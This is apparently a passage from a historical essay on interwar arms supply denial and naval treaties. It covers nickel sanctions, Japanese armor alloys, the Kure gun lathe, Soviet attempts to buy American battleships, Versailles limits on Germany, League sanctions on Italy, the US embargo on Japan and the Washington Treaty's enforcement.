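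The Spectator's *Minerals and War* (1935) was sympathetic to the plan and said it had met very little criticism, but raised two difficulties. A country planning a war could stockpile minerals first, and Canada might face compensation claims from nickel shareholders whose dividends had fallen. The article treated the compensation claims as a minor problem, since Canada would lose only one customer for a limited time. It took stockpiling more seriously, and said the whole doctrine depended on whether a country could fight on its stockpiles.

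Holland answered that no sane government would start a war it could not continue indefinitely. Stocks were expensive and could go out of date, and Germany had collapsed in 1918 mainly for lack of minerals, despite its purchases in 1914 and the mines it captured later. This answer is reasonable for a long war, in which armies use up metal at an enormous rate, but not for building a few battleships in peacetime, which takes much less metal.

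Holland's main evidence against relying on substitutes was British steel in the First World War. Many British steel furnaces were lined with magnesite bricks, and Britain had bought almost all of these from Austria, now an enemy. It had to find magnesite in Greece, ship it under naval guard and learn to make the bricks. Only five or six British firms had ever made steel for shells. Output rose from 145,900 tons in 1915 to well over a million in 1917. Holland was surely right that the delay cost lives. But Britain solved the problem in about two years, with help from neutral suppliers that his scheme would have cut off, so the episode is better evidence that a cut-off delays production than that it stops it.

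British ministers objected more fundamentally that banning exports of raw materials would harm ordinary trade. In December 1933 the Labour MP David Kirkwood asked for a ban on nickel exports, arguing that 90 percent of the world's supply came from the British Empire and that nobody could make armaments without it. Walter Runciman, President of the Board of Trade, replied that a ban would harm many ordinary industries and that "it is not in our power to stop the supply of nickel universally" (Hansard (1933)). Canada by then made its own trade policy, so Britain would have had to persuade the Canadian government, much as the United States later had to persuade the Dutch. Sir Thomas Inskip, the Dominions Secretary, went further in May 1939, saying that every common raw material had a use in war, so a ban on all of them would amount to an embargo on trade in general (Hansard (1939)).

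The British government could not tell what Germany's imported nickel was for, or exactly how much Germany was buying. When MPs worried in 1933 that German purchases were rising fast, a minister said that Germany reportedly used the metal largely for coins, and that he was not sure he could ask any government the real purpose of its purchases (Hansard). The Spectator put Germany's imports of crude nickel in 1934 at close to 30,000 tonnes, which would have been more than half of the world's output in 1929 and looks much too high. The Board of Trade could find only 1,104 tonnes listed as Canadian in German records, and could not say how much of that had come through Rotterdam (Hansard).

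Holland agreed with the ministers about peacetime. He wrote that nobody could estimate what a country's industry legitimately needed, that no group of nations would agree to ration another's imports, and that trying would give the target a fair excuse for war. His sanction applied only to a state that had already attacked another. A country that laid down a forbidden battleship in peacetime would have broken the Washington Treaty without becoming an aggressor, so it could have gone on buying nickel even if every government had adopted his plan. But he hoped the sanction would help disarmament indirectly, by making countries feel safe enough to negotiate.

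The threat could also backfire. A CIA review of *The Economic Weapon*, a history of sanctions from 1914 to 1945, describes how fear of being cut off drove Germany, Japan and Italy to seek self-sufficiency by seizing territory rich in raw materials. In May 1939 a British trade minister told the Commons that Germany's recent imports of low-grade nickel ore seemed to be an attempt to set up an alternative supply (Hansard). The American mining engineer H. Foster Bain, in *Mineral Sanctions, War, and Peace* (1944), concluded from the sanctions on Italy and Japan that withholding minerals was a measure of war rather than of peace. The geologist C. K. Leith was more hopeful in *The Problem of Mineral Sanctions* (1944), blaming the failure of sanctions against Italy on a badly chosen list of minerals and a lack of preparation.

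### Japan's low-nickel armor

Holland believed that one metal could replace another only with a serious loss of efficiency. Japan's navy tried such substitutions in its armor steel. DeRocher and Meye report that it used seven types. Three of them, VC, VH and NVNC, were the same nickel-chromium alloy put to different uses, and were much like American armor. Another three, MNC, CNC and CNC2, came out of experiments to save nickel and chromium by using molybdenum and copper instead.

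Copper was a good substitute for nickel because Japan mined enough of it, and using it reduced the amount of nickel that Canada could withhold. Molybdenum was a less obvious gain because most of it came from the United States, although Korea, then a Japanese colony, had recently started to produce some.

It is hard to say how much quality the Japanese navy gave up by using less nickel, because none of the twelve plates fired at in the American tests of 1946 was CNC or CNC2. The Americans did test MNC and another steel containing copper. Japan used these alloys for plates of uniform hardness, and every such plate tested did worse than the American average. But so did most of the face-hardened plates, which were VH and had the full amount of nickel. The 15-inch VH plate fell well short of its American equivalent. A shortage of nickel therefore cannot be the main reason Japanese armor was inferior.

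Dirt in the steel and weak heat treatment explain more of it, and perhaps carbon does too. The Japanese plates contained much more carbon than American ones, which makes steel harder to treat without leaving it brittle. *Japanese Research and Development* likewise found that Japanese armor was slightly stronger under tension than American wartime armor but stretched less before breaking. Isolating the alloy's effect would require two plates of the same thickness and treatment that differed only in their metals. The pair of 3¼-inch plates comes closest. It is weak evidence, but it suggests that replacing some of the nickel with copper did the armor little harm.

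In the delay formula, r for nickel was therefore the time it took to develop and adopt a new alloy, not to find a new mine. Japan did this work before nickel became critically short later in the war, when its steelmakers made other steels with little or no nickel. They also had trouble getting good pig iron, and sulphur and phosphorus levels in the steel rose. In the armor, however, the average level of each stayed below 0.02 percent, so the navy probably kept the best materials for it.

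### The German lathe at Kure

Large machine tools resemble lithography machines more closely than minerals do, because few firms know how to make them. The tubes of a heavy gun fit together properly only if each is cut very accurately. Workers cut them on a lathe, which spins the tube while a cutting tool shaves it to size. The *Yamato*'s 21-metre guns needed a gigantic lathe.

Japan bought such a lathe from Wagner, a firm in Dortmund. The story comes from machine-tool enthusiasts, so the details are shaky. *one of the big ol boys*, a post on a Canadian hobby metalworkers' forum, says that the lathe weighed 219 tons and reached the Kure arsenal in 1938. johnsmachines' *Bismarck Lathe* dates the purchase to 1937 and says that only Germany, Britain and the United States could have built it. It says Japan chose Germany to keep the British and Americans from learning how big its new battleships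 were.

If only Britain, the United States and Germany could supply the lathe, Britain and the United States could not have denied it to Japan by themselves. They would have needed help from Germany, which had signed a pact with Japan in November 1936 and had no reason to give it. They could only make the purchase awkward for Japan, because ordering a lathe that large would have revealed the size of the guns. The Dutch government, by contrast, can block the sale of an EUV machine on its own.

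Japan also probably did not need the lathe to start making the guns. According to NavWeaps, the first one was completed in March 1938. A lathe that arrived that year could hardly have done much of the work, so Kure probably made the first gun on machines it already had. Kure and the ironworks at Muroran had earlier produced about 40 16-inch guns, according to NavWeaps. The German lathe may have helped Japan make the remaining guns faster or better. Without it, Japan might have lost some months, though nobody seems to have estimated how many.

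Once the lathe was in Kure, Wagner had little left to withhold from Japan. Japan needed only 27 of the guns, and the lathe was durable. After the war it went to Kobe Steel, which used it to make ship crankshafts, and it remained in use until recently. ASML, by contrast, retains some hold over customers after delivery because it has to keep servicing its machines.

Ordinary machine tools may have mattered more to Japan than the giant lathe. *Japanese Research and Development* attributes the country's failure to mass-produce new light guns to a shortage of good materials and machine tools. In 1942 the Japanese captured a 40-mm Bofors anti-aircraft gun and decided to copy it, but they could not start production in time to use it, and the few copies they assembled did not work properly. A ban on machine tools in the 1930s might have left Japanese battleships with even weaker defences against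 aircraft, which sank the *Yamato* in 1945.

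## Was any power held back because others refused to supply it?

No treaty power failed to build a battleship because a foreign supplier refused to sell. The Soviet Union, which had not signed the Washington Treaty, did fail to build one. From 1936 it tried to buy battleships, armor and 16-inch guns in the United States but got little more than drawings, and it could not make enough good armor at home. However, the American government never decided to deny the Soviets a battleship, and several other countries sold them designs and parts.

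In three other cases, governments deliberately restricted supplies: to Germany after the First World War, to Italy in 1935, and to Japan in 1940 and 1941. The restrictions caused a long delay in battleship construction only in Germany, where the victors had also closed most of the country's own arms factories.

### What the Soviet Union could no longer make

Tsarist Russia built its own battleships. In St. Petersburg, the Izhora and Putilov works made armor plate, and Putilov and Obukhov made heavy guns, according to *Stalin's Big-Fleet Program* (Hauner 2004). Russia completed its last battleships during the First World War, and the country did not lay down another for about twenty years. Britain had paid its armor makers to keep their plant and skilled staff when orders were few, but the Soviet heavy armor industry stagnated.

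Late in 1935 Stalin decided he wanted an oceangoing fleet. The plan of June 1936 called for 24 battleships, which Naval Gazing (2019) divides into 8 of 35,000 tons and 16 of 26,000. Soviet factories were already producing tanks and aircraft in huge numbers, and propagandists promised modern warships just as quickly. But the country had no boilers for the most powerful turbines and lacked good optical equipment for aiming guns. Hauner adds that its gun factories could not yet make or test a 16-inch gun. So Stalin sent diplomats abroad to buy what was missing, including whole battleships if anyone would build them.

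### The attempt to buy a battleship in America

The main Soviet agent in the United States was Sam Carp, who said he was a brother-in-law of the Soviet premier, Vyacheslav Molotov. He later told a congressional committee that Moscow had commissioned him in 1936 to buy $100 million worth of battleships and other equipment, according to Papers Past's *Soviet Warships*. At first his company wanted to buy parts that Soviet yards would assemble into one or more battleships.

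Moscow also seems to have wanted the means to produce armaments itself. In August 1937 the New York Times reported that a Soviet commission was negotiating for a 35,000-ton ship with nine 16-inch guns and hoped to buy three more like it. Evening Star's *Battleship Construction* (1937) relays the story and adds that the commission was studying how Americans made guns and armor, and had invited American technicians to help set up plants in Russia. Such plants would have helped Stalin more than any single ship, because they would have made him much less dependent on foreign suppliers.

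Carp hoped to buy from the Bethlehem Shipbuilding Corporation, whose parent company was one of the three American armor makers, but Bethlehem would not sign. Joseph Green ran the State Department office that handled arms exports. His *Memorandum by the Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions Control* describes a 1937 visit from Carp's lawyer, a former congressman named Scott Ferris, who wanted the government to drop its objections. Green told Ferris that the obstacle was Bethlehem's unwillingness, not any objection by the government.

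Admiral William Leahy, the acting secretary of the navy, told Green that Bethlehem was unwilling because it knew it could not supply the plans, materials or guns without constant help from the Navy Department. Leahy doubted the company could make armor of the proper quality on its own. He was certain it could not make 16-inch guns, which he believed only the navy's own arsenals could then make in the United States. The navy was not prepared to give Bethlehem that much help, and Leahy thought doing so for a foreign battleship would go against government policy.

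The American government thus owned a chokepoint and could block the sale without an export control, simply by doing nothing. In September 1937 Leahy told Green offhand that he expected no objection on grounds of secrecy to Carp's applications to export nine 16-inch guns worth $2.25 million, ammunition worth $2.5 million and armor worth $275,100, which can have been only a small part of a battleship's armor. He thought the navy might even let Carp have three turrets. But a licence to export the guns was useless to Carp unless somebody would make them.

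### Was the refusal American policy?

President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the sale to go through. Leahy told Green that the president had recently said he hoped the Russians would succeed in buying a battleship. Some naval officers strongly opposed selling arms to a communist government, and Leahy admitted that they might have made indiscreet remarks to the companies, though he insisted that they spoke only for themselves. Green thought the remarks could wreck the deal and embarrass the government, but Leahy did not seem very worried.

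By December 1937 Carp was seeking two contracts, one for a complete battleship built in America and another for plans, materials and guns to take to the Soviet Union. Ferris told Green that Charles Edison, the assistant secretary of the navy, was about to call the companies and the hostile officers together to end the obstruction. Green telephoned Admiral Leahy, who had never heard of the meeting.

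The companies wanted the government to say that it favored the sale, but officials would say only that they did not object. According to Yost's *Memorandum by the Assistant Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions*, William Francis Gibbs, a leading naval architect, had agreed to design a battleship only after receiving a hint that the government would welcome it. When the plans were ready, Gibbs showed them to Edison and discussed them with Roosevelt, but Edison did not tell Leahy that he had them. Yost concluded that there was "considerable crossing of wires" in the Navy Department.

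Gibbs then asked Leahy and Green to state that the ship would benefit the United States, but neither would. Green said that no official could properly urge a citizen into a commercial deal. But Leahy was greatly impressed by the design, which he put at about 60,000 tons, nearly twice the size of any warship then afloat. He saw no objection to building it in America, and pointed out that the navy could take the ship over if an emergency arose during construction. He left the final decision to the State Department.

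The department had to consider the naval treaties, since the United States was negotiating a new size limit with Britain. In May 1938 it told London that 45,000 tons was the lowest figure it could accept, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*. A 60,000-ton ship for Stalin would have undermined that limit. Warshipsresearch's *Gigantic Russian battleships* (2011) says that Washington had no objection to a ship of 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns, and Gibbs's firm later drew up a design for one. The treaty talks therefore reduced the size of the ship but didn't rule out selling Stalin one.

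Carp was another obstacle. A vice president of the Electric Boat Company told Green in January 1938 that no shipbuilder trusted Carp enough to sign with him, and that a respected intermediary could have closed the contracts without great difficulty. This was probably too optimistic, because a better intermediary would still have needed someone to make the guns. Soon afterwards a Soviet trade official asked Green what had gone wrong. The American firms had told the official that they could not get a clear answer about policy. Green thought the policy had been clear, but said the firms feared endless difficulty over an expensive contract that would take years. When Green suggested a meeting of everyone involved to settle the misunderstandings, Carp declined for the time being.

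In early 1939 Carp told Green that finding American firms to supply the guns and aiming equipment was still one of his main problems. Congress was considering a bill that would let the army and navy help Latin American governments build up their forces. Carp asked whether the bill could cover all "friendly nations", so that he could buy guns directly from the American government, but Green saw no chance of that.

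A Soviet naval mission under Admiral Ivan Isakov arrived that winter, and the talks shifted towards destroyers. In May the navy objected to releasing parts of the destroyer plans because they contained military secrets. On 1 July it gave a much more favourable ruling. An aide said, in a remark Green recorded, that the ruling followed a long discussion between Roosevelt and Edison and rested on a memorandum the president had signed. In August the navy cleared a torpedo tube for release, but Yost passed on its warning that nobody could spare the time for the engineering work. By the autumn the navy expected its own programme and the merchant fleet's to fill every American shipyard, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to Gibbs and Cox, Inc* (1939).

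Accounts differ on when the talks ended. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Maritime Book Review* (2008) says that the United States suspended cooperation after the Soviet Union invaded Poland in September 1939. Hauner says that the talks broke off when the Soviet Union invaded Finland on 30 November. But according to Green's *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of Controls* (1939), Gibbs had already told him that he only wanted "to give the project a decent burial", and the Soviet mission received the bad news in a letter dated 28 November. The project was all but over by then, and the invasion of Finland two days later made a revival politically hopeless.

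Bureaucratic reluctance explains more of this than policy does. Maddux (1976), in *United States-Soviet Naval Relations in the 1930's*, concludes more generally that a president's policy depends on the cooperation of subordinate officers. But the navy's policy of not making guns or supervising armor for foreign customers also mattered a great deal, and Roosevelt apparently never ordered the navy to do either. He was willing to let private firms sell a battleship they could not build without the navy.

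The United States also got nothing for holding back, because American officials hardly tried to use their leverage over Stalin and never said what they wanted in return. In June 1938 he walked unannounced into a meeting with the American ambassador to press for a battleship, and according to Hauner he was prepared to settle pre-revolutionary debts to speed up the purchases.

### What other countries sold

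Other governments and firms were less reluctant, even those hostile to communism. Britain was not interested and France hesitated over plans for smaller warships, but the Italian firm Ansaldo delivered plans for a 42,000-ton battleship, which Soviet designers used to develop their own. Another Italian company built the Soviet navy a very fast destroyer leader, the *Tashkent*, while Italy and the Soviet Union were backing opposite sides in the Spanish Civil War. The Soviet Union also ordered turbines from Brown-Boveri in Switzerland and naval guns from Škoda in Czechoslovakia.

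Germany became the Soviet Union's main foreign supplier after the two countries signed their non-aggression pact in August 1939. That October, over sixty Soviet experts arrived in Berlin with a list that included naval guns of every size, rangefinders and a full set of plans for the battleship *Bismarck*. In return the Germans wanted wheat, manganese and oil. In 1940 they let the Soviets tow away a half-finished heavy cruiser, the *Lützow*. The Germans also had six spare 15-inch guns with their turrets, and Soviet designers reworked two battlecruisers to carry them, but none of these guns had arrived when Germany invaded in June 1941.

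Hauner suggests that Stalin's wish to keep this equipment coming may help explain why he refused to believe that Germany was about to attack. If so, supplying it gave Germany considerable influence over him. But Hauner says the idea needs more research, and Stalin had stronger reasons to avoid war in 1941, including the state of his army.

Suppliers did not form a bloc against the Soviet Union. Its foreign purchases helped with design and machinery but did not provide what it needed most, a large amount of thick armor.

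### The Soviet battleships

The Soviet Union started building four battleships of the *Sovetskii Soyuz* class, whose design had grown to about 59,000 tons. Naval Gazing's *Soviet Battleships Part 2* (2020) reports that the plan for 1939 called for 10,000 tons of armor, but the mills delivered only 1,800 tons, and inspectors rejected over half of that.

Even before inspections, Soviet mills' 1939 armor output was about half of what the British armor industry could make at its lowest point, and at most 900 tons of it were usable. Each Soviet battleship needed slightly more armor than the *Yamato*, which carried over 20,000 tons, so at the 1939 rate the armor for a single ship would have taken more than twenty years. Output would surely have risen with practice, but it was starting far below what the ships required.

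Quality was also a problem. For plates more than about 8 inches thick, the mills gave up on soaking the face with carbon and used a simpler method of face-hardening. To make up for the missing carbon-rich layer, they hardened the whole plate, which made it brittle. Japanese armor had also been worse than American armor, but Japan could make it in quantity.

Attempts to produce more turbines at home failed completely. Soviet plants were overloaded, so shipyards had to import propeller shafts, and the yards had only half the workers they needed. In 1940 inspectors found that builders had put 70,000 rivets of inferior steel into the bottom of one ship, and the navy cancelled the ship that October. When Germany invaded, the most advanced of the other three was 20 percent complete and two years from launching, and the Soviet Union never finished any of them.

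Hauner says that Soviet factories could not yet make or test 16-inch guns, while Naval Gazing says they had finished a dozen by the time of the invasion and fully tested one. Naval Gazing is probably right about 1941, since the test gun helped defend Leningrad and still exists. Hauner may be describing the situation when the programme began. Leahy thought no private American firm could make these guns, but they were among the few parts of the ship that Soviet industry delivered on time, so Stalin lost little by failing to buy them in America.

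American armor would have helped more, but a battleship would still have taken years to build. An American yard took about three and a half years to build the *North Carolina*, laid down in October 1937. A sister ship begun for Stalin in early 1939 would have been ready in mid-1942 at best, a year after the German invasion, and the US Navy might well have kept it. Parts shipped to Leningrad would have gone to a project that was short of workers and turbines. American reluctance probably delayed the Soviet battleships, but the war would have stopped them anyway.

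### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

The Allies went further with Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 banned it from importing arms, but that alone would have had little effect, because Germany could make its own and had invented Krupp armor. So the treaty also confined arms production to factories that the Allies approved, and ordered the rest closed. It allowed Germany six old battleships, no submarines and no new armored ship of more than 10,000 tons. Allied inspectors supervised the destruction of machinery until they left at the start of 1927.

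The Allies lengthened r, the replacement time in the delay formula, by removing Germany's own means of production. This required Germany's military defeat and inspectors inside its factories, backed by armies on the Rhine, so nobody could have done the same to Japan or Italy in peacetime.

The Germans protected their skills by working abroad. Krupp acquired a stake in the Swedish gunmaker Bofors and sent designers there. A front company that German shipyards set up in the Netherlands in 1922 designed submarines for Finland, Turkey and Spain. The German army tested aircraft and tanks in the Soviet Union. Neutral countries and the Soviet Union, another outcast, were thus willing to help Germany get around the treaty. Krupp was also still allowed to make some heavy guns, so Germany never lost the skill of making them as completely as the Soviet Union did.

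In 1929 Germany laid down the *Deutschland*, a nominally 10,000-ton ship with six 11-inch guns. Hauner notes that she fitted none of the categories in the naval treaties. Hitler rejected the disarmament terms in March 1935 by announcing an air force and conscription, as ibiblio's *Developing Dangers 1936-1937* recounts. That June, Britain accepted a larger German navy in a bilateral agreement that breached the Versailles Treaty. Eleven days later, Germany commissioned its first new submarine, having prepared the parts in secret. It laid down the *Bismarck* in 1936 and completed her in August 1940.

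The Versailles restrictions kept Germany from building a full-sized battleship for about fifteen years, a much longer delay than any interwar embargo caused. They ended because the Allies stopped enforcing them. Germany had kept its designers and steelmakers, so it then needed only about five years to build such a ship.

### The League's sanctions on Italy

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and within days the League of Nations found that Italy had broken the covenant. From 18 November most members stopped lending to Italy, buying its goods and selling it arms. They also stopped selling it certain materials, including nickel, chromium, manganese, tin, rubber, iron ore and scrap. This came close to the mineral sanction Holland had proposed six years earlier.

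The League's sanctions list left out oil, coal, pig iron and steel. Italy could not buy iron ore from League members, but it could buy the steel they made from it. The committee that drew up the list had concentrated on goods that League members controlled, and the United States, a non-member, could have replaced much of the oil. France also feared driving Mussolini towards Hitler, and Mussolini let it be known that he would treat an oil sanction as an act of war. Leith and others thought the League had chosen the wrong minerals.

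A League committee of experts reported in February 1936 that a general oil embargo on Italy would take effect in about three to three and a half months if the United States held its oil sales to their normal level. Roosevelt's government asked American companies to keep to that level voluntarily, but many sold more. A proposal to give the president legal power to limit such sales died in Congress. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later said that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week, but the experts' longer estimate is easier to believe.

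The nickel ban had no visible effect on Italy's new battleships. Italy laid down the *Littorio* and the *Vittorio Veneto* in October 1934, launched both in the summer of 1937 and completed them in 1940. The sanctions lasted only eight months, until July 1936, and would not have delayed a firm with that much nickel in stock. To delay the ships, League members would have had to persuade Germany and the United States to join the ban and keep it going for years after Ethiopia had fallen.

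### The American embargo on Japan

The United States restricted exports to Japan in steps. In July 1938 it asked American companies to stop selling aircraft to countries that bombed civilians, and the companies largely complied. It could not legally single out Japan for a trade embargo until a 1911 commercial treaty lapsed, so in July 1939 it gave the six months' notice required to end the treaty, according to ibiblio's *Relations With Japan 1938-1940*.

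On 2 July 1940 Congress gave the president power to control exports for national defense, and Roosevelt used it the same day. *Proclamation No. 2413, Signed by President Roosevelt, July 2, 1940* (Roosevelt, 1940) required a licence to export chromium, molybdenum, vanadium, armor plate, optical glass, metalworking machinery and many other goods. Oil, scrap iron and nickel were not on the list. In August the government began refusing Japan licences for aviation gasoline and most machine tools, and on 16 October it banned exports of iron and steel scrap to nearly every country outside the Americas except Britain. By the following winter Japan could no longer buy American copper, lead, aluminum, pig iron or steel products.

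It is hard to find a battleship that the embargo prevented. The controls came too late to affect the *Yamato*, which Japan launched in August 1940, or her sister ship, the *Musashi*, commissioned two years later. By the time the licensing law passed, Japan had probably already made most of their armor and guns, and the giant German lathe had been at Kure for about two years. Japan converted the third ship, the *Shinano*, into an aircraft carrier after losing four carriers at Midway in June 1942, and it abandoned a fourth ship at an early stage. Shortages of steel and other materials may have contributed to those decisions, but by then Japan was at war and had more urgent uses for those materials.

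The oil cut-off affected Japan's decision to go to war far more than it affected Japanese shipbuilding. On 26 July 1941, as Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch East Indies did the same. From August Japan could buy almost no oil, and its stocks would last at most two years, or less if the fleet had to fight. In October the chief of the naval general staff told his colleagues that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour.

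Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop all the oil. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argue that he intended to keep allowing some sales, and that officials turned the freeze into a complete embargo by refusing to release the dollars Japan needed to pay for them. The main official involved was Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state. Waldo Heinrichs argues that Roosevelt wanted the full pressure, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union while Germany was advancing on Moscow. If Anderson and Utley are right, subordinates made the policy towards Japan harsher than the president intended, much as naval officers had done with the Soviet battleship.

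Scholars also differ over how far the embargo caused the war. Michael Barnhart traces the conflict to a much older search for self-sufficiency. Japanese officers had concluded from the First World War that a country without its own raw materials would lose. That search led Japan into China, and the fighting there made it more dependent on American supplies. The political scientist Scott Sagan puts more weight on the choice Japan's leaders faced in 1941 between giving up their conquests and fighting before the oil ran out.

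Both accounts seem partly right. Japan's leaders had accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States at a conference on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, so the embargo did not create their ambitions, but it gave them a deadline. Without the embargo, they might have waited to see whether Germany would beat the Soviet Union, and by the spring of 1942 they might have decided against going to war.

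American officials held back from stronger measures before 1941 because they thought embargoes on a strong country carried a serious risk of war unless superior force backed them up. In September 1940 the ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, warned that the Japanese might answer an oil embargo with a sudden attack. He expected that the army or navy might launch it without the government's knowledge, but the government approved the attack when it came.

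The cut-off did give the United States some influence. On 20 November 1941 Japan offered to withdraw its troops from southern Indochina in return for oil and an end to the freeze. The Americans also wanted Japan to leave China, and Japan's leaders would not agree to that for any amount of oil.

### How the cases score

The table scores each case against the main conditions for denial leverage. It separates the materials where the answer differs.

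| Withheld goods | Suppliers united | No ready substitute | Slow to replace | Suppliers willing to keep it up | Effect on battleships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: thick armor | Partly | Yes | Yes | Never agreed to try | Probably some delay |
| Soviet Union: 16-inch guns | Mostly | No | No | Never agreed to try | Little |
| Germany: arms and arms plant | Partly | Yes, once the Allies closed factories | Yes | Until the early 1930s | About fifteen years |
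| Italy: nickel | No | Stocks probably sufficed | Not tested | For eight months | None visible |
| Italy: oil | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not tried |
| Japan: scrap and machine tools | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Little |
| Japan: oil | Yes | Yes | Yes, except by conquest | Yes | Little, but it hastened war |

Armor for Soviet battleships came closest to being a chokepoint. The plate was hard to make, the Soviet Union had lost the skill, and money and terror did not restore it quickly. But the countries that could have sold the plate had no common policy, and Britain was itself buying armor from Czechoslovakia.

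Only the oil cut-off of 1941 met all the conditions. But the Japanese navy still had enough fuel to reach the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Denial is therefore much safer for the suppliers if the target cannot seize what they withhold, or would gain nothing by seizing it.

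## What held the naval treaties together, and what could be done when Japan left?

The Washington limits on battleships mostly held for almost fifteen years, although no member could have stopped another from building. Battleships were so expensive that every government had a reason to want fewer of them, and Britain and Japan both expected to lose a building race against the United States. A forbidden battleship would also have taken years to build, so the other members would have had time to notice it and start one of their own. When Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, the others had no way to hold it to the limits and could only raise them and build bigger ships themselves.

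### The cost of a race

In 1921 the governments of the three largest naval powers were all struggling to pay for their warship-building programmes. British output fell by 9.7 percent that year (Maurer and Maurer, 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*), and the owners of several big newspapers attacked warship construction as waste. In the United States, Senator William Borah led a campaign in Congress for a conference to cut naval spending. Japan's navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, had drawn up a plan for sixteen modern capital ships, but had come to think Japan could not afford them and wanted an excuse to drop the plan.

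Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington*, concludes that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. That fits Katō's plan well but the American ships less well, because the United States had already spent $332 million on the fifteen unfinished ships it offered to scrap, according to Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*. The British case is disputed. In July 1922 the MP Walter Elliot told the Commons that Britain had never really meant to build the four huge ships it gave up. Leopold Amery, speaking for the Admiralty, answered that without the treaty Britain would have had to complete those four, then build four more, and then another four (Hansard (1922)).

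Governments wanted limits to save money, but none would stop building without some assurance that its rivals would stop too.

### The threat of outbuilding

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by listing the ships each navy should scrap. The first three columns of the table come from his proposal, in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The fourth gives the tonnage the three countries finally agreed to give up, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

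| Country | New ships (tons) | Older ships (tons) | Total proposed | Total agreed | Treaty ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 618,000 | 227,740 | 845,740 | 771,000 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 172,000 | 411,375 | 583,375 | 591,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 289,100 | 159,828 | 448,928 | 415,000 | 315,000 |

France and Italy each received a ceiling of 175,000 tons and had to scrap nothing at first.

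The new American ships alone came to more tonnage than the whole battle fleet that the treaty later allowed the United States. If each country had finished the ships it had planned or under way and added them to those it kept in 1922, the United States would have had about 1,119,000 tons, Britain 752,000 and Japan 557,000. Japan would have had half the American tonnage and Britain two-thirds, while the treaty ceilings gave Japan 60 percent and Britain equality. Both therefore got a better ratio by signing. The United States gave up a large lead that it had not yet fully paid for.

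Hughes used much the same argument on Tokyo, which wanted a ratio of 70 percent. In a telegram (U.S. Department of State, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*), he told his ambassador that Japan's real ratio was nearer 50 percent than 60, counting the work already done on unfinished ships. He wrote that asking for more than 60 meant going back to competitive building.

Katō asked the navy's leaders in Tokyo what to do. In the reply Costlow quotes, they called 70 percent "absolutely mandatory" but accepted less because Japan obviously could not compete with the United States in numbers. This is the best evidence that being able to outbuild Japan gave the Americans leverage, since the Japanese navy itself named American shipbuilding as its reason for conceding. Katō also thought the treaty benefited Japan, even at 60 percent, because it limited Britain and the United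 States, which were much stronger.

The American threat does not explain the whole bargain, because Japan also got something in return. Article XIX of the treaty stopped the United States from building new bases or fortifications in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain from doing so in Hong Kong. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, thought this left Japan in unchallengeable control of East Asian waters.

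It is also hard to say how real the threat was. A month before the conference, President Warren Harding told a friendly journalist off the record that if the others wanted a race, the United States would "go to it". According to Arms Control Wonk, Congress would not have supported a vigorous buildup, but Maurer and Maurer think a British or Japanese refusal would have helped Harding get the money. For the threat to work, Britain and Japan only had to believe it. Katō thought it a foregone conclusion that Japan could not keep up, and the British chancellor, Austen Chamberlain, had little doubt that the Americans would outstrip Britain.

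Unlike denying a rival supplies, building more ships than it does works even if the rival makes everything at home. But it costs far more. A country that refuses to sell armor loses some sales, while one that builds two battleships for each one its rival builds has to pay for and crew both.

### Noticing a breach

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each member had to tell the others when it authorized a replacement ship, when it laid the keel, and what the ship's dimensions and weight would be. Amery told the Commons that members also relied on dockyard visits by one another's naval attachés, the officers posted to their embassies, and had "substantially, to trust each other's honour". Colonel Josiah Wedgwood, an MP and former warship designer, wanted international inspectors and said he would not mind French or German experts inspecting British yards.

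For battleships, trust and attachés may have been almost enough. Suppose Japan had laid down one battleship more than the treaty allowed, and the Americans had taken a year to notice and start their own. If both ships took three and a half years to build, Japan would have had ten battleships instead of nine, against the Americans' fifteen, for one year. The new American ship would then have restored the six-ship gap, and Japan would have had one more ship to pay for. That small, temporary gain would hardly have justified starting a new arms race.

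A navy could lie about a ship's size much more easily than it could hide the ship. The treaty measured "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel, which a foreign attaché could not measure from the dockside. Italy laid down the *Littorio* in 1934 as a 35,000-ton ship, but she displaced more than 40,000 tons when completed. The other members did not respond with oversized ships of their own while the treaty lasted.

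### The treaty's rules on building for others

Articles XV to XVIII dealt with warships that members built for or handed over to other countries. The articles are in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922).

- Article XV let a member's yards build warships for a country outside the treaty, but only within the treaty's limits on size and guns.
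- Article XVI required the member to tell the others when it signed such a contract and when it laid the keel, and to give the ship's dimensions.
- Article XVII stopped a member at war from using a warship that its yards were building for someone else.
- Article XVIII stopped members from giving, selling or otherwise transferring warships to any foreign navy.

These rules closed loopholes. Without Article XV, a British firm could have sold a South American navy a battleship with guns above the 16-inch limit for members' own ships. Article XVII barred members from taking over warships that their yards had built for other countries, as Britain did in 1914 with two Ottoman battleships. Article XVIII kept members from lending surplus ships to an ally instead of scrapping them.

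None of this gave the members any leverage over one another. The rules applied equally to members that kept their promises and members that broke them, and they did not entitle anyone to cut off a member that cheated. They also covered only complete ships, so they did not stop British or American firms from selling armor plate, guns, turbines and machine tools to anyone.

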